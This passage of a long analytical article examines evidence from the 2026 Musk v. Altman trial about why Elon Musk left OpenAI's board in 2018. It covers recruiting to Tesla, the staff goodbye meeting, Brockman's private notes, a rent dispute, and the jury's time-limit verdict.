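
The size of the cap matters to Musk's case. He testified that he could accept a nonprofit with a capped for-profit arm. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on the cap, he answered, "It depends on how high". The cap multiple had doubled between Zilis's note and the draft. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers left it to a jury to decide when Musk knew enough to sue. DW reported that she accepted the jury's advisory finding that he had sued too late. That finding was about filing deadlines, so it does not settle how much he understood in February 2019.

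OpenAI announced the for-profit company on 11 March 2019. That afternoon Musk sent Altman a Bloomberg story headlined "AI Research Group Co-Founded by Elon Musk Starts For-Profit Arm". He asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in the new company, and Altman answered seven minutes later that he was "on it". OpenAI describes this as Musk's only feedback on the draft it had sent him five days earlier, but he was reacting to the Bloomberg headline. Altman later recalled that OpenAI offered Musk equity at the time and Musk declined. If that is right, Musk had no stake by choice. In the message, he did not object to the for-profit arm itself. As in January 2018, he was worried that the public would think he was more involved in OpenAI than he was.

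## What the 2026 trial added

*Musk v. Altman* went before a jury in Oakland in late April 2026. Over the next three weeks the court released texts and emails from February 2018, a month almost absent from the 2024 releases, along with much older and later correspondence. These documents are better evidence than the testimony because the people who wrote them were not writing for a jury.

### Recruiting from OpenAI

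Musk wrote in 2019 that Tesla had been competing with OpenAI for some of the same people. The exhibits confirm this, but they also show that Musk started the competition while he was on OpenAI's board.

According to OpenAI, Musk asked it in early 2017 to send a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's self-driving program. Sutskever, Brockman, Karpathy and their colleague Scott Gray spent a lot of time on it. In June Musk hired Karpathy as director of Tesla Vision. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes an exhibit in which Musk joked by email that "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me" but said he had had to do it. He evidently expected his colleagues to blame him for the loss.

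In October 2017 Musk told Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, that he had "no problem if you pitch people" at OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, he was asking Brockman and Sutskever that same month to promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. He may not have seen a contradiction. When he leased OpenAI's office in 2016, he wanted it to "house OpenAI, Neuralink, and maybe some SpaceX or Tesla people", and he may have thought of them all as working for him in some way. But his co-founders might have used OpenAI's staff for a start-up he had no part in.

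By early 2018 Musk wanted to recruit the founders as well. The Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla* reported evidence that he proposed bringing Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to Tesla to lead a new AI lab. He also proposed giving Altman a seat on Tesla's board, or making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary. Zilis had already sketched an event at which Tesla would present a lab to rival Google's and Facebook's. She then drew up nine scenarios for reaching AGI, most centered on Tesla. Altman would run AI at Tesla in one scenario, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, whose success Musk most feared, would do so in another.

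The founders turned him down. In February Zilis told Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, that they thought Musk was "an incredible human being" but that he "really hasn't done his homework" on AI. In September 2017 they had raised a different objection with Musk, that they feared how much power he would have. Zilis was passing on the founders' opinions, but she was writing to Musk's own office and had no obvious reason to make them harsher.

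Musk and Zilis exchanged texts on 16 February 2018, four days before he told the staff he was leaving. According to The Verge, he may have just told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever in a video meeting. Zilis asked whether she should stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", or begin to distance herself. Musk told her to stay close, but added that "we are going to actively try to move three or four people" to Tesla. He expected more to follow, though Tesla would not actively recruit them. Zilis reported that Sutskever had been "visibly devastated" by the news, and that Musk might be able to recruit him if he wanted to.

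Musk's claim about competition is true, but he left out his own part in it. He had hired one of OpenAI's first researchers eight months before he resigned, and he was discussing whom to hire from it next while he was still a director. To his credit, he did leave the board, as a director who plans to hire away a laboratory's staff should. But the conflict of interest he cited was by then largely a result of his decision to build AI at Tesla, so it cannot explain that decision.

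### The goodbye meeting

On the last day of testimony, Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's "chief futurist", gave the fullest account of the goodbye meeting of 20 February 2018. He had been a full-time employee for about two months at the time of the meeting. According to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters, Achiam said that almost everyone at OpenAI attended, around 50 or 60 people. Altman asked Musk a few questions and then let the employees ask theirs.

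Achiam recalled Musk giving two reasons for leaving. Tesla was going to speed up its work on AI and would recruit engineers who might otherwise work for OpenAI, creating a conflict. Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to work separately so that he could move faster. In its public announcement that day, OpenAI mentioned only the conflict. Musk did not mention DeepMind or Google in his posts a year later, unless he meant to include them in his disagreement with the team.

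Several members of the safety staff asked what would happen if Musk started a race to build AGI. Achiam told him that such a race was unsafe and "reckless" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Achiam testified that Musk then called him a jackass. His colleagues later gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass on it, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Musk denied in his testimony that the incident took place (The Verge, 2026).

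The trophy is fairly good evidence that something like this happened, since people rarely commission one for an event that didn't occur. What the staff were asking about matters more than the insult in explaining why Musk left. They would probably not have worried about a race unless Musk had told them he meant to compete in one. However, Achiam is not a neutral witness, since he agreed under cross-examination that his equity in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million.

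OpenAI's account of the exit is much like Achiam's. It says Musk told his colleagues as he left that he supported their plan to raise billions of dollars but did not believe it would work, and that he would build AGI at Tesla instead. Achiam works for OpenAI, so the two accounts do not really confirm each other.

Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) cited eight unnamed people and appeared almost a year before Musk first sued. They described a speech that was mainly about the conflict of interest, and said few people at OpenAI believed this was the real reason he left. They said Musk told Altman in early 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google, offered to take it over and run it himself, and left when the founders refused.

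Semafor acknowledged "some truth" to the rivalry, because Tesla had already hired Karpathy away from OpenAI. Its sources may have conflated two episodes. Musk demanded to lead a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, whereas in early 2018 he proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, though that would also have put him in charge. Semafor also wrote that he had already contributed $100 million, but *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by OPB, puts his contributions at $38 million.

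The staff's disbelief does not prove much by itself, because most of them had not taken part in the founders' negotiations and could only guess at Musk's reasons for leaving. If Achiam remembers the meeting correctly, Musk had also made guessing easier by telling them that he thought OpenAI was losing to DeepMind.

### Time, confidence and the email to Gabe Newell

Musk testified that he had left to focus on Tesla and SpaceX, as he had written in 2019. Older exhibits give this some support. In November 2015 he promised Altman as much of his time as would be useful, even if that hurt SpaceX and Tesla, because "action should follow belief". By July 2016 he was telling Birchall that he had had "very little bandwidth to think about the company". By OpenAI's own account, he put off a new for-profit in late 2017 to give himself time to deal with the Model 3.

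Musk was short of time, but he had been since OpenAI's first year. His workload therefore explains well why he was seldom there, but less well why he resigned in February 2018.

He gave a different explanation in private. In November 2018, nine months after leaving and three months before his posts, Musk wrote to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the video game developer Valve. He said that his involvement in OpenAI was now "very limited". He still gave it some money and heard from Altman every few weeks, but he did not spend time there. The Verge quotes his reason:

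- He had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to be an effective counterweight to Google and DeepMind.
- He had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead", because Tesla had billions of dollars a year in cash flow to build hardware and at least "a dark horse chance" of keeping Google honest.

This is the best evidence of his motive that the trial produced. Musk was writing privately to someone outside the dispute, more than five years before he sued. He may have had one reason to slant the account, because he suggested that he and Newell talk about it at some point and may have wanted to interest Newell in Tesla's work. But the account agrees with what he had told his co-founders on 1 February 2018, that only Tesla could hope to compete with Google.

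The email also changes what "focus on Tesla" means. In 2019 Musk wrote about engineering and manufacturing problems, which suggested he was too busy making cars to help run an AI laboratory. He described Tesla to Newell as the place where he would do what OpenAI could not. Both can be true, because Tesla was struggling to build the Model 3 and Musk also wanted it to build AI. But he told the public only about the engineering and manufacturing problems and the competition for staff.

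Musk had doubts about OpenAI before the quarrel over control. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because the sense of urgency was not as high. His co-founders had not yet refused him anything important, so his loss of confidence was not simply an excuse he found after losing the argument in 2017.

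### How the witnesses explained his departure

Altman's explanation was more personal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports his testimony that he "felt he abandoned us" as Musk withdrew his commitment and money. Altman said Musk trusted only himself to make decisions that were not obvious to others. He attributed Musk's departure to jealousy, at a time when Musk was preparing a competitor.

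The exhibits support the part about a competitor if it means the lab at Tesla, since Musk did not launch xAI until 2023. They contain no evidence that he was jealous of OpenAI in February 2018. Jealousy was unlikely because he thought then that OpenAI was going to fail.

Altman also recalled the founders asking Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. Musk answered that perhaps it should pass to his children, which Altman called a "particularly hair-raising moment". Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Their testimony helps explain why the founders refused Musk's terms. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI or fold it into Tesla, and that he "picked up his marbles and went home" when he could do neither.

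One exhibit confirms OpenAI's claim that Musk withheld money in the middle of the negotiations, a point the earlier emails left open. Musk announced on 20 September 2017 that he would stop funding OpenAI, but Birchall had written to him in late August that he had "held off" on the usual quarterly gift, and asked whether to go on doing so. Musk said yes. It is less certain whether Musk meant this as pressure, because Birchall seems to have paused the payment before asking him.

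Musk's case depended on his claim that he was deceived. He recalled suspecting in 2017 that he was being "swindled". If that suspicion made him leave, his 2019 posts omitted his most serious reason. Tact could explain why he did not mention it publicly, but he did not mention it to Newell either, and he told Newell that he was still giving OpenAI money. He may well have had suspicions in 2017, but it is hard to believe that he left because of them.

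These witnesses were describing events more than eight years old, and nearly all of them had something to lose. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and he owned a competitor that would have gained from OpenAI's defeat. Zilis had close ties to both sides. Where the testimony agrees with the documents, it adds mostly descriptive detail. The Newell email is more reliable evidence of what Musk felt in February 2018 than any of the testimony, including Musk's own.

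### Brockman's private notes

Musk's lawyers quoted several lines from Brockman's journal entry of 6 November 2017, and OpenAI answered with longer extracts, which include "the true answer is that we want him out". OpenAI admits that the founders privately considered removing Musk from the board.

Brockman and Sutskever were then deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions for continuing as a nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected a "very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit. He thought Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called doing so "pretty morally bankrupt".

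Musk treats these lines as a confession. OpenAI says the two men were worried about deceiving him and therefore never accepted his terms. The remark about a lie reads more like Brockman talking himself out of lying than planning to do it. But OpenAI also says that the preference for a for-profit "was not a secret", and Brockman can hardly have believed that when he predicted that Musk would correctly accuse them of dishonesty. Twelve weeks later, Brockman promised Musk only that OpenAI would *try* to remain a nonprofit, and this entry makes his wording look more careful.

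The same entry is fairly favorable to Musk. He warned the two men that fundraising was very hard and complained that he had never expected to provide 70% of the cash. He predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. But Brockman found him "super supportive of us trying", and Musk offered to take a lesser title if that would help attract someone else. Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong to push him out.

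The private note matters because Musk's co-founders had little incentive to meet his demands in January 2018 if they would have been relieved to see him go. Musk had not read the note, so it cannot be why he resigned, and his co-founders did not show him any such relief. On New Year's Day 2018, Sutskever called him the "most overwhelmingly competent person in the world", and Brockman told him "it's an honor to work alongside you".

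OpenAI adds that when Musk backed the ICO in mid-January, he also congratulated the founders on a successful fundraise and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. If OpenAI's account is right, the ICO is unlikely to be the disagreement he mentioned in 2019, because he wanted it too for a while. OpenAI published no message from Musk to support this account. In his email of 31 January, Musk wrote only that he had "considered" the idea.

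### A quarrel over rent

The trial exhibits also complicate Musk's claim that he and OpenAI parted on good terms. In November 2018 OpenAI and Neuralink, which shared a building, were arguing about rent. Greg Smithies, who ran Neuralink's finances, warned Birchall that OpenAI would probably be "willing to sue" if Neuralink paid nothing. He blamed OpenAI's accountants, who needed the payment to get OpenAI through its nonprofit audits. In January 2019, a month before his posts, Musk offered $250,000 for 2017 and $1 million for 2018.

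This was a dispute between finance departments, and Musk offered to pay, so it hardly refutes him. He and Altman were also still talking. In March 2019 Altman texted him to check how the announcement of the capped-profit company would describe Musk's past role, and offered some news about Hassabis. Musk agreed to a phone call. His February 2018 text to Zilis is more awkward for him, because he wanted her to stay friendly with OpenAI while Tesla tried to recruit its staff.

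### The verdict

The nine jurors took two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims the same day, OPB reported.

Three claims had reached the jury: that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that any harm had occurred before the cut-off date for each claim, which was 5 August 2021 for breach of trust, 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft. The August dates are exactly three and two years before Musk filed his federal complaint, and the November date is exactly three years before he added Microsoft as a defendant.

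The jurors therefore had to decide when the alleged harm took place, not whether anyone had wronged Musk. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that they answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit. Nobody asked them why he left the board in 2018, and they could have reached the same verdict whichever explanation they believed.

One exhibit shows that Musk's own staff recognized early on that Altman's term sheet described a for-profit. Zilis forwarded it to Birchall on 31 August 2018, and Birchall called it a "Pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He doubted that it fitted the story of a "noble cause for humanity". The released exhibits do not show whether Birchall told Musk.

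Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" Gonzalez Rogers had said in court that there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.
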